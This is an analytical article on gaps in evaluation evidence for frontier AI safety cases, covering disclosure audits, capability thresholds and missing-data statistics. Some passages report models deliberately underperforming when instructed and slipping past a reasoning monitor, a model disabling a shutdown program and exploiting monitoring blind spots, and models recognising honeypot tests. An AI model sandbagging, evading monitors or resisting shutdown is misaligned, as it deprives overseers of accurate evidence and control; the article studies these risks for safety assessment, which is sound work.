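# Untested risks and missing evaluation results in safety cases for frontier AI models

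## Safety cases and the ways an evaluation result can be missing

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have written safety cases for decades, for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal ones to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have worked on applying the method to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

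Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Some results are always missing. A developer may never have tested for a particular danger, may have tested an earlier version of the model, or may have kept a result private. Whoever has to approve or criticise the release then needs a rule for the missing result, which could be to count it in the model's favour, count it against the model, or replace it with an estimate of the risk. The right rule may depend on why the result is missing and who lacks it.

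### Claims, arguments and evidence

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, takes its definition of a safety case from the British Defence Standard 00-56, which requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" for a given application in a given environment. A change in environment can invalidate a safety case for an AI model. For example, a case that relies on the developer monitoring every user no longer holds if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers set during training), because anyone could then run the model unmonitored.

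*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope describes the system, its setting and the conditions under which the case holds. The objectives state what "safe enough" means; in one example, the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The arguments break each objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The evidence is the observable facts that support those claims, such as test results, expert judgements and records of how the company works. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise.

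Suppose a developer claims that releasing its model poses no unacceptable risk. To support this, it might argue that the model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, citing a low score on questions about laboratory work. Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument and expect early safety cases for AI to rely on it. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list assumptions needed to infer such a claim from the score. The evaluators must have considered every relevant route to harm. The test must be a good proxy, so that a model unable to do the test tasks is also unable to do the dangerous one. The evaluators must also have drawn out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify these assumptions, and they propose that regulators stop development where the justification is inadequate.

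A model that clearly has a dangerous ability needs a different argument, for instance that safeguards will keep anyone from using that ability. Evaluations can support this argument by showing that attacks on the model fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which automated attackers get a fixed number of attempts to extract harmful help, and the model passes only if every attempt fails. (A system card reports a developer's tests and safeguards when it releases a model. Buhl and colleagues observe that system cards arguably make inability arguments already, without presenting them as such.) AISI points out that trusting this kind of evidence requires a separate argument that the attackers were capable and had good reason to try hard.

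Safety engineers worry that these cases rely too heavily on testing. Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and test flights are one step among many. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises a similar objection to Google DeepMind's argument that its models are incapable of scheming, or covertly pursuing their own goals. According to the review, the case relies almost exclusively on behavioural tests and contains no argument that this one type of evidence is adequate. If a test result is missing, such a case has little other evidence to support its conclusion.

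### Hazards, configurations and capability thresholds

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. For a frontier model, the hazards are the ways it could cause serious harm, such as helping someone build a weapon or breaking into computer networks.

Evaluators who test "the model" may be testing any of several versions of it. Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points in the process. A configuration is a checkpoint together with the tools, computing budget, prompts and safeguards it runs with. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations with identical weights. Fable 5.1, for general use, has additional safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, relaxes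 some of them. The company also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which is useful for testing because it answers most questions that the finished product would refuse. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra as a pre-release checkpoint, as a helpful-only checkpoint and in two configurations with safeguards.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's framework, its company-wide policy on severe risks, requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of weapon, and CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare specialists needed to develop new kinds. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds in biology similarly separate help for novices from help for experts. Determining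 whether a model has reached a threshold can take time. OpenAI first judged that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and needed further evaluations before concluding that it did (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Buhl and colleagues require a safety case to justify the threshold as well as report which side of it a model falls on, by explaining why a model below the threshold is safe enough to release.

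### Six kinds of gap

The evidence fits into a grid, with a row for each hazard and a column for each configuration. A gap is a cell for which the reader of the safety case has no usable result. The grid below describes a hypothetical model that its developer sells in two configurations, Standard and Max. Max runs the same checkpoint with more computing time per task. Each test has 100 tasks, and the capability threshold is 50 tasks solved. Only an all-knowing observer could fill in the whole grid, because the developer doesn't know that the hazard in the bottom row exists.

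| Hazard | Standard | Max |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | 35 solved | Gap: developer ran the test on Standard only |
| Attacks on computer networks | 12 solved | Gap: developer tried 40 tasks, 9 solved, then stopped |
| Help with a chemical weapon | Gap: a test exists, developer did not run it | Gap: a test exists, developer did not run it |
| Covert sabotage of the developer's research | Gap: no valid test exists | Gap: no valid test exists |
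| Mass manipulation of voters | Gap for outsiders: 20 solved, unpublished | Gap for outsiders: 26 solved, unpublished |
| Copies at many banks making the same error at once | Gap: nobody thought of it | Gap: nobody thought of it |

If nobody thought of a hazard, the developer's records will not mention it. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, calls this a threat-model coverage gap. An attacker who works through a fixed list of harms, however thoroughly, cannot find a harm that is missing from the list. Gaikwad tested a current open-weight model with non-English prompts and found harms that English benchmarks miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives AI agents relying on outdated information as an example of a problem that tests before release may not reveal.

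Other hazards are widely recognised but have no valid test. Covert sabotage is one example. Evaluators can test for it with a "honeypot", a situation in which the model could do harm and seemingly escape notice. But Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a honeypot can only reveal bad behaviour. Good behaviour proves little, because a sophisticated model may recognise the test. A test can also lose its validity over time. Anthropic intends to drop an evaluation of whether models can design DNA fragments that evade gene-synthesis companies' screening, because it increasingly doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work biologically.

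Sometimes a test exists but nobody runs it, often to save effort. Anthropic states that it may omit uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a harmful task, for models that do not push the frontier, since the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, so it prioritizes biological evaluations and uses them as indicators for both. An outside tester can also decide not to run a test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its reasoning tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention rules would have exposed the foundation's private questions. A safety tester with confidential questions about weapons would face the same problem.

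The top row of the grid covers gaps where the available result comes from another configuration of the model. The clearest real example is OpenAI's "Pro" products, which spend more computing on each answer. In the *GPT-5* system card, OpenAI treated its safety results for gpt-5-thinking as "strong proxies" for gpt-5-thinking-pro and did not rerun those evaluations. It made an exception for biology, where the model was near the High threshold and the extra computing could lift it further. That exception was sensible, and by making it OpenAI in effect admitted that results do not always carry over. There is no record of a similar exception for GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) found that the system card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. After readers corrected them, they accepted that Pro is probably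 the same underlying model with additional computing, but they still recommended that independent teams test it.

An evaluation may also be left unfinished. AISI ran four evaluations of abilities that could help GPT-6 Astra evade monitoring, but it could not complete the agentic ones, in which a model acts over many steps, so it made no claim about how well monitors would work overall. The missing part of an unfinished evaluation is rarely a random sample, and here it was the part closest to real use. Similar caution applies to the 9 tasks solved out of 40 in the invented grid, because the developer may have started with the easy ones.

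Finally, the developer may have run the test but not published the result, as in the voter-manipulation row. Outsiders can seldom confirm this. Mahajan and the co-author could not rule out that OpenAI had tested GPT-5.4 Pro internally, but they would have bet "significant money" that it had not tested the model as thoroughly as GPT-5.4 Thinking.

### What the developer knows and what a reader can know

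The developer of the invented model has complete results in four of the twelve cells, and an outside reader has them in two. The reader also can't distinguish the chemical-weapon row, which the developer never tested, from the manipulation row, for which it kept the test results private.

The developer and the outside reader can also reasonably draw different conclusions from the same missing result. The developer wants to know what the chemical test would have shown, and it can reason from the model's other scores, from earlier models and from what it knows about the training data. It learns nothing new about the model from the missing score, because it skipped the test on the basis of information it already had. The outside reader has to reason about the developer as well. A blank in the manipulation row is a mild warning if the company normally publishes reassuring scores, but the reader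 can infer very little from it if the company has never published manipulation results for any model.

Readers can also have a score without knowing which model version or settings produced it. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) quotes a disclaimer from OpenAI's announcement that the scores are the maximum at any effort setting. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told the magazine that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran the evaluations. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 has a similar problem. Its summary of catastrophic risks says that all the evaluations were run on the final checkpoint. A few pages later, the card says that several results relevant to CB-1 come from an earlier helpful-only checkpoint, because the final one tended to refuse the tasks. Anthropic had good reason to use the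 earlier version, and it calls that version representative, but a reader who stopped at the summary would attribute those scores to the final checkpoint.

### Missing results and misleading ones

Unlike a missing result, a misleading one gives a number, but the number is wrong, usually because the test drew out too little of the model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from cybersecurity in their paper on what evaluations can and cannot do. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. They conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound. A score above a capability threshold is therefore more conclusive than a score below it. OpenAI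 also describes its results for Astra as a lower bound.

A model might also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do so on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions on which it had underperformed. The experiment shows that a falsely low score could get past this kind of monitor, but it isn't evidence that Astra underperforms unprompted. Scores can also be falsely high. OpenAI suspects that Astra's memory of old software flaws inflated its perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks.

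The distinction matters for the statistics because methods for missing data generally assume that the filled cells are correct and estimate the empty ones from them. They don't detect a wrong entry, so it distorts the estimates for neighbouring cells.

An entry can change category when a developer stops trusting the result. On Anthropic's evaluation of influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated, meaning it no longer separated stronger models from weaker ones, and because it used simulated people instead of real ones. Both objections are fair, but the score was a sign of danger, and without it the cell counts as a gap for which no valid test exists. The effect of this change on the safety case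 depends on the rule for gaps.

### Three rules for a gap

Under the pass rule, a missing result counts as if testing had shown acceptable risk. The invented developer never ran the chemical-weapon test on Standard, so under this rule Standard goes on sale without extra safeguards against chemical misuse. Under the fail rule, a missing result counts as if testing had shown unacceptable risk, so the developer must add the safeguards that its framework requires above the threshold or hold the model back. Under the imputation rule, someone fills the gap with an estimated risk, given as a number or a range. An analyst who starts from the 35 biological tasks solved might estimate that Standard would solve between 25 and 55 of the chemical ones, a range that includes the threshold of 50.

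The same choice comes up within a single test when a model refuses some of the questions. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how behind biological weapons, with an indicative threshold of 80%, and Astra refused many of them. OpenAI reports a score of 63.33% if refusals count as unsolved, as under the pass rule, and 90.00% if they count as solved, as under the fail rule. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its own scores, which assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. Applied to OpenAI's figures, that method would give 38 right answers out of 44, or about 86%, so Astra is below the threshold only if its refusals count as unsolved.

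## Which results frontier developers leave out of the public record

How much the choice of rule matters depends on how many gaps there are. Several groups have tried to count them, but their figures are hard to compare because some counted models with no safety result and others counted results that lack the details needed to interpret them.

### Models with no published safety result

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety evaluation results that it could match to a specific model for 31 releases, or 3.6%, according to a Reuters story summarised in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The results were available at or before launch for nine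 of the 31, and only afterwards for the other 22. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. For the remaining 13, the company apparently disclosed something, but no result for a specific model.

The count gives every release the same weight, but many of the 857 are probably small models or close variants of one another, since the nine companies average about 95 releases each. A developer could reasonably test the largest model in a family and argue that the smaller ones are less dangerous, although readers could rely on that argument only if it were public. The 3.6% may therefore exaggerate how many dangerous models lack a result. It can also make testing of the other 31 releases look more thorough than it was, because a release needs only one published result to be counted, even if the test covered a single hazard. The figure can't show whether Chinese companies disclose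 less than American ones, since SemiAnalysis reviewed only Chinese companies.

It also can't show how many models went untested. China Economic Review notes that the companies could have run tests privately, and there is some evidence of tests whose results readers can't use. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, regularly evaluates Chinese models and works with an industry alliance to recruit companies. In July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from three companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that CAICT's tests have identified high risks but that most of the results don't name the model. Readers learn that some Chinese models did badly but can't fill in any cells for most of them. If the companies know which scores are theirs,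 only outsiders are missing these results.

Outside testers sometimes supply missing evaluation results after a model is released. In October 2026, a Chinese AI-safety group published tests of DeepSeek's latest model. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still switch off a program meant to shut it down, exploit blind spots in monitoring, and obey deceptive instructions during long tasks. Anyone who had assumed the model would do well on such tests was too optimistic. Results for one model are weak evidence about the hundreds of others, and testers may choose models they expect to be interesting.

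### Results without the details needed to read them

Even when a result is public, readers often can't tell how the evaluator obtained it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gathers public evaluation results into one database and flags what each report leaves out. (Two of the team, Anka Reuel and Michael Hardy, are the Stanford researchers who criticised the reporting of GPT-6 Astra's scores.) In June 2026 the database held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

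Those models and benchmarks make a grid of almost 3.7 million cells, and the database has results for 49,865 of them, about 1.4%. Most of the empty cells don't matter much, since few people need a 2021 model's score on a 2026 test. But anyone comparing two models on a particular hazard should expect one of the scores to be missing.

The team first checked whether each report included the minimum information needed to repeat the test. For an ordinary benchmark, this means the maximum length of the model's output and the temperature, which controls how random its answers are. For an agentic test, it also includes the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. The reports omitted at least one of these items for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. They never gave the plan or the limits for agentic tests.

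The agentic figure is the most worrying for a safety case. Agents can do much better with a larger budget, so a reader who doesn't know the limits can't tell which configuration the score describes. An undocumented temperature, by contrast, will seldom change anyone's mind about a hazard. Disclosure is worse when developers report on their own models. The team found 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark for which both the developer and an outsider had published a score. On average, the outsiders reported only 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers reported none.

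A second measure is how well the benchmarks themselves are documented. Reuel and colleagues list 28 items that a reader might want, including what the benchmark is supposed to measure, how it is scored and what its known limitations are. The median benchmark has three of them (10.7%). Much of the information comes from summaries that a program writes from each benchmark's paper and web pages, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have such a summary. The median benchmark is therefore probably one without a summary, and its low score may partly reflect what the software failed to collect, such as good documentation in a paper that the database doesn't draw on. The missing test settings are stronger evidence of poor reporting, although they too depend on what the database's sources recorded.

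The team also found that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party has published a score, so nobody can check it against another. When several organisations did report on the same metric, their scores often disagreed. In 94 of the 181 such groups of scores, the difference exceeded the team's threshold of 5%. Some of those differences are probably due to chance, since the threshold doesn't account for the size of the test, and others to differences in settings. Even so, the scores disagree much more often than a reader of a single score would guess.

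For safety benchmarks, the developer is the only source of a result in 0.8% of cases, compared with 15.1% for agentic benchmarks and 12.5% for general ones. The low safety figure is weak evidence that outsiders do most of the safety testing, because the database takes its results from common testing software, public leaderboards and volunteers' contributions, which favour public benchmarks that anyone can run. Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from other kinds of test, such as a trial of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, or a set of confidential questions about weapons. If the database included many such tests, the developer-only share for safety would almost certainly be higher.

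Reuel and colleagues deliberately give no grades and set no pass mark. Their tool shows what is missing, and readers decide which rule to apply.

### Gaps that cluster by type of developer

A smaller audit shows how uneven the gaps can be. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined whether the public record on 62 AI systems, up to 12 August 2026, could support forecasts of AI progress. The audit isn't about safety tests, but it covers two quantities that also matter for safety. One is training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, which people often use as a rough guide to its abilities. The other is the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time.

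Of the 62 systems, 35 are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and 27 are closed. All 35 open-weight systems have a compute estimate, but none has a time horizon. Of the closed systems, 26 have a time horizon but only eight have a compute estimate, and every closed system from 2026 in the sample lacks a compute estimate. Each of the 62 systems has at least one of the two figures, but only seven, all closed, have both. An analyst who wants to learn how the time horizon rises with compute, and then use that to estimate the horizon of an untested open-weight model, has only those seven systems to work with.

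Missing compute figures and missing time horizons have different causes. Companies with closed models generally decide whether to disclose their training compute, whereas METR decides which models' time horizons to measure. A missing time horizon for an open-weight model therefore isn't a sign that its developer is hiding something. Costa warns against treating the missing compute figures as a random sample, because disclosure depends on the developer, the date and whether the model is open.

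Costa chose systems that were historically important or useful for the attempted forecast, and lists four others that were already public but are not in the sample, so the audit's proportions don't apply to AI models in general. The record also depends heavily on METR's programme, which produced 52 of the 71 measurements and similar pieces of quantitative evidence. If METR's tasks favour some kinds of model, all 52 could be wrong in the same direction.

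### Tests before and after safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI, found that most companies reported only one of two kinds of test. Tests run before a model's safeguards are in place measure what it is able to do, and tests run afterwards measure whether it refuses. Readers need both results, even when a developer has published a lot about a hazard.

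One experiment on chemical weapons tested four models in two ways. The researchers first asked questions about potentially dangerous chemistry that were harmless enough for the models to answer. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
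|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

A reader who saw only the first column of scores would think GPT-4o and o1 were equally dangerous. A reader who saw only the second would think o1 was much like Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 knows far more and would be more dangerous if someone bypassed its safeguards or stole its weights. The experiment is also limited because the researchers had no access to the models without safeguards and used the harmless questions as a stand-in.

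The survey of company reports covers seven systems, and the reporting it describes is rather worse than the headline finding suggests. OpenAI reported tests of o1 both before and after safeguards. Anthropic reported tests of Claude 3.5 before safeguards, using a "low-refusal" version that it didn't clearly define. Google and Alibaba reported only tests after safeguards, for Gemini 1.5 and Qwen-2.5 respectively. There was hardly anything to classify for the other three systems. Meta said it had found no meaningful help for malicious actors in Llama 3.1 but gave no details, DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1, and OpenAI had given only a risk rating for the model behind Deep Research.

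All of these models are now old, and parts of the survey were out of date when it appeared in July 2025. It says the system card for o3, the model behind Deep Research, is still to come, although OpenAI had published one that April. At least some reporting has improved since then. For example, SecureBio tested versions of GPT-6 Astra with and without safeguards. But the survey's method is still useful. For each hazard, a reader can check whether a report gives results both with and without safeguards.

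### How five companies compare

The broadest current comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For each edition, a panel of independent experts grades AI companies on the American school scale of A to F. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies. The grades below are for the five American ones, counting London-based Google DeepMind as part of Google. Risk assessment includes testing for dangerous capabilities, and information sharing covers what a company makes public.

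| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | B- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D- | F | D | D | F |

The main division is still between the three leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the other two companies, Meta and xAI. A year earlier, the institute's 2025 edition found that, of the seven companies it covered, only those three leaders reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities. Since the winter 2025 edition, Meta's overall grade has risen from D to D+, and xAI's has fallen from D to F.

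The leading three companies have the same grade for risk assessment, while Anthropic is ahead of the others on information sharing. The panel graded eight of the nine companies in the index higher on sharing information than on assessing risk, and graded Meta the same on both, which suggests that secrecy is only part of the problem. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two grades combine different indicators and a panel of outsiders can't give full credit for tests it doesn't know about. A company with excellent private testing would probably also get a low grade for risk assessment.

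A grade for a whole company also doesn't show which hazards its reports cover. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published long, detailed system cards recently, but their coverage of the same hazard can differ. Both companies would get a tick for "chemical and biological risks" on a checklist, which wouldn't show that OpenAI relies largely on its biological tests to assess both kinds of risk. A checklist of tests run would also include Anthropic's manipulation test of Mythos 5.1, even though Anthropic considers the result inconclusive.

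### Evidence that developers choose which results to publish

None of these counts shows that a company saw a bad result and withheld it. The clearest direct evidence of selective publication comes from outside safety. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a popular website that ranks models by having people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and make only some of the scores public. Meta tested 27 private versions leading up to the release of Llama 4. The site's operators rejected the charge of unfairness and said that all developers were welcome to submit more models.

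Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if nobody cheats. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and luck in the voting typically moves each score about 10 points up or down (a standard deviation of 10). The highest score would be about 20 points above the true level on average. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so part of the best one's lead would have been real, but a reader who sees only the winning score can't tell how much.

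For a dangerous capability, a developer that wanted to look safe would publish its lowest score. A model that would solve half of all possible tasks is exactly on the threshold of 50 in the invented grid. If the developer gives it five tests of 100 tasks each, the lowest score will average about 44, and publishing only that score would make the model appear comfortably below the threshold. OpenAI also reports selectively when it gives Astra's maximum score across effort settings, but for dangerous capabilities that selection is cautious.

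It is not known whether any developer has done this with safety results, and it would be hard to find out. Singh and colleagues could detect the private versions because they were available on a public website, where the researchers could ask each one who had made it. Outsiders have no similar way to detect a safety test run inside a company.

Outside testing removes some of this discretion, because a developer can't withhold a bad score on a test that someone else runs and publishes. In December 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index that applies the same tests to models from different developers. It combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals hold up against common tricks for getting around them (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). But the index only measures how well models refuse harmful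 requests and answer harmless ones with their safeguards in place. For evidence of what a model could do without those safeguards, readers still depend mostly on the developer and the few testers to whom it gives access.

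## Why a result is missing and what silence implies

The reason a score is missing determines what a reader can infer from its absence. If a power cut erased the score, its absence is no evidence about the model, but if the developer withheld it because it was alarming, its absence is a warning to a reader who has some reason to suspect this. Statisticians sort the causes of missing data into three cases, which go back to Donald Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976).

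### Rubin's three cases

O is the set of results a reader can see, M is the set of missing results, and R is the pattern of full and empty cells in the grid. P(R | O, M) is the probability of that pattern given both the visible and the missing results.

Results are missing completely at random if the pattern has nothing to do with any of them:

P(R | O, M) = P(R)

For example, if a power cut wipes a random tenth of the files, the remaining scores still fairly represent the full set, though less precisely.

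Results are missing at random if the pattern may depend on the results that the reader can see, but not on the missing ones as well:

P(R | O, M) = P(R | O)

Results are missing not at random if the pattern depends on the missing results themselves, even once the reader has taken the visible ones into account:

P(R | O, M) ≠ P(R | O)

In *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) add to each condition a term for background facts that are always known. For a system card, these would include the developer's name and the release date.

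The term "missing at random" is misleading, because the gaps can follow a strict system. Suppose developers have 100 models, and 40 of them score high on a biology test. Half of those 40 would also do dangerously well on a chemistry test, as would a tenth of the other 60, so 26 of the 100 are dangerous in chemistry. The developers run the chemistry test on all 40 high scorers but on only ten of the others, chosen at random. They find 21 dangerous models among the 50 they tested, or 42%. A reader who knows the biology scores can correct this figure. One of the ten low scorers tested was dangerous, which suggests six among all 60, and adding the 20 dangerous high scorers gives the true total of 26.

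The correction fails if the developers test none of the low scorers, because the reader then has nothing to extrapolate from. It also fails if the biology scores are private. The results would still be missing at random for the developers, who can see the scores, but an outsider would see only the 42%.

Rubin worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that produced the gaps. For a Bayesian, who updates a prior probability using evidence, the results must be missing at random and the parameters of that process must be "distinct" from those of the results. The second condition means that learning how a developer decides what to test would not change the reader's estimate of how dangerous its models are. But a careless company may both test less and build riskier models, in which case its low rate of testing is a bad sign even if it chose the skipped tests at random.

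The terms have caused some confusion among statisticians too. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) points out that Rubin's paper never used the phrase "missing completely at random", and that authors use "missing at random" in two senses. Rubin's condition covers only the pattern of gaps that occurred, whereas most later authors require it to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. Suppose a developer would have hidden a bad score but happened to get a good one and published everything. Its system card meets Rubin's condition, since nothing is missing, but its reporting fails the stricter one, which is the relevant test for anyone judging its record over many releases.

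### Sorting the real reasons for a gap

Most of the usual reasons for a missing result can be either harmless or informative, depending on how the decision was made.

| Reason for the gap | At random, or completely at random, if | Not at random if |
|---|---|---|
| Broken infrastructure | The fault had nothing to do with the model | Long runs crash most, and abler models make longer runs |
| Cost | The developer skipped the test because of scores that readers can see | The developer paid only for tests it privately expected to go well |
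| Short access before launch | The launch date alone set the limit | The model's behaviour made it slow to assess |
| Saturated test | Earlier models, with public scores, had already saturated it | The developer set the result aside because this model scored near the top |
| Secrecy about dangerous details | The developer withholds every result of that kind | The developer withholds only the results where the model succeeded |
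| Unwelcome score | Never | Always |

Short access is the best documented of these reasons. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected access times disclosed by developers and testers, using a draft by Claude that miclchen spot-checked. METR had seven days with a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 and three weeks to evaluate GPT-5. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks. The list omits the many models for which nobody disclosed a duration, so it may not be representative.

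A gap caused by a launch date chosen for commercial reasons is close to random, because the date should have little to do with what a test would have found. But Apollo Research, a safety lab that also examined Claude Opus 4.6, gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop. A less puzzling model might have needed fewer experiments, in which case the gap came partly from the model and partly from the schedule.

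A result missing because the test was saturated is more worrying, since a model has to do well on a test to saturate it, as Mythos 5.1 apparently did on Anthropic's manipulation test. These gaps are therefore concentrated among the most capable models, and anyone who fills them with the average of the remaining scores will underestimate the missing scores.

Missing results can also make models look more dangerous than they are. Anthropic may omit uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, and outside testers tend to pick models they expect to be interesting. Both practices leave dull, reassuring results out of the record. The missing results also need not all lie at one end of the range. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, contrast two well-studied examples. In surveys of earnings, the people with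 the lowest and highest earnings are the least likely to answer. In online product reviews, customers with extreme opinions are the most likely to write. Safety results could resemble the reviews if developers publicise the reassuring ones, outsiders publicise the alarming ones, and nobody publicises those in between.

### Updating on silence

Bayes' rule turns these considerations into a number. Suppose 10% of models are unsafe and every developer has tested its model. Developers publish the result 90% of the time if the model is safe and 40% of the time if it is unsafe. Among 1,000 models, that gives:

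| | Published | Silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Unsafe | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Of the 150 silent developers, 60 have an unsafe model, so silence raises the probability from 10% to 40%. In symbols:

P(unsafe | silent) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.4

If developers publish safe and unsafe results at the same rate, silence leaves the probability of an unsafe result at 10%. If they publish 90% of unsafe results but only 40% of safe ones, silence lowers that probability to about 2%.

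The strength of silence as evidence depends on how much more likely it is for an unsafe model than for a safe one. In the main example it is six times as likely (60% against 10%), which raises the odds that the model is unsafe from 1:9 to 6:9. The ratio is large mainly because developers of safe models are rarely silent. If they published only half of their results and developers of unsafe models withheld all of theirs, silence would be only twice as likely for an unsafe model, and the probability that the model is unsafe would rise from 10% to only 18%.

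Readers can infer less from a missing result where most developers publish none. SemiAnalysis found published results for only 3.6% of the 857 Chinese releases it reviewed. If 10% of those models were unsafe and none of the unsafe ones had published results, 10.4% of the models without results would be unsafe. A missing result from one of these companies should therefore barely change a reader's estimate of the risk, and it is no reason to think the model safe.

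### Why the published results cannot settle the matter

The 40% depends on the publication rates, and a reader has no obvious way to learn them. All that the reader sees is 810 safe results, 40 unsafe ones and 150 blanks. Several accounts of how developers behave would produce exactly these numbers:

| Account | Unsafe models in total | Safe results published | Unsafe results published | Unsafe share of silent models |
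|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers hide bad results | 100 | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| Gaps are random | 47 | 85% | 85% | 4.7% |
| Only safe results go missing | 40 | 84% | 100% | 0% |

No statistical test on the published results can distinguish between the rows, because they are identical in everything the reader can observe. Chen and colleagues describe the problem using the response probability, which is the chance of seeing a result given its value. Estimating it would require knowing how many results of each value are missing, which nobody has observed.

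Molenberghs and colleagues proved that the problem is general. Any fitted statistical model in which results are missing not at random can be split into three factors, which describe how common each pattern of gaps is, how the visible results are distributed within each pattern, and how the missing results are distributed given the visible ones. Only the first two affect how well the model fits the data. An analyst can therefore replace the third with the assumption that missing results are distributed like comparable visible ones. In the new model, results are missing at random and the fit is exactly as good, but the predictions about the missing results can be very different. In the example, the replacement lowers the predicted number of unsafe models among the 150 from 60 to about seven.

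Some statistical software offers a test of whether results are missing at random. Molenberghs and colleagues explain that such a test is valid only if the alternative it considers is correct, and that the data can't confirm this for the missing results. An analyst with strong independent reasons to believe in that alternative can still make progress.

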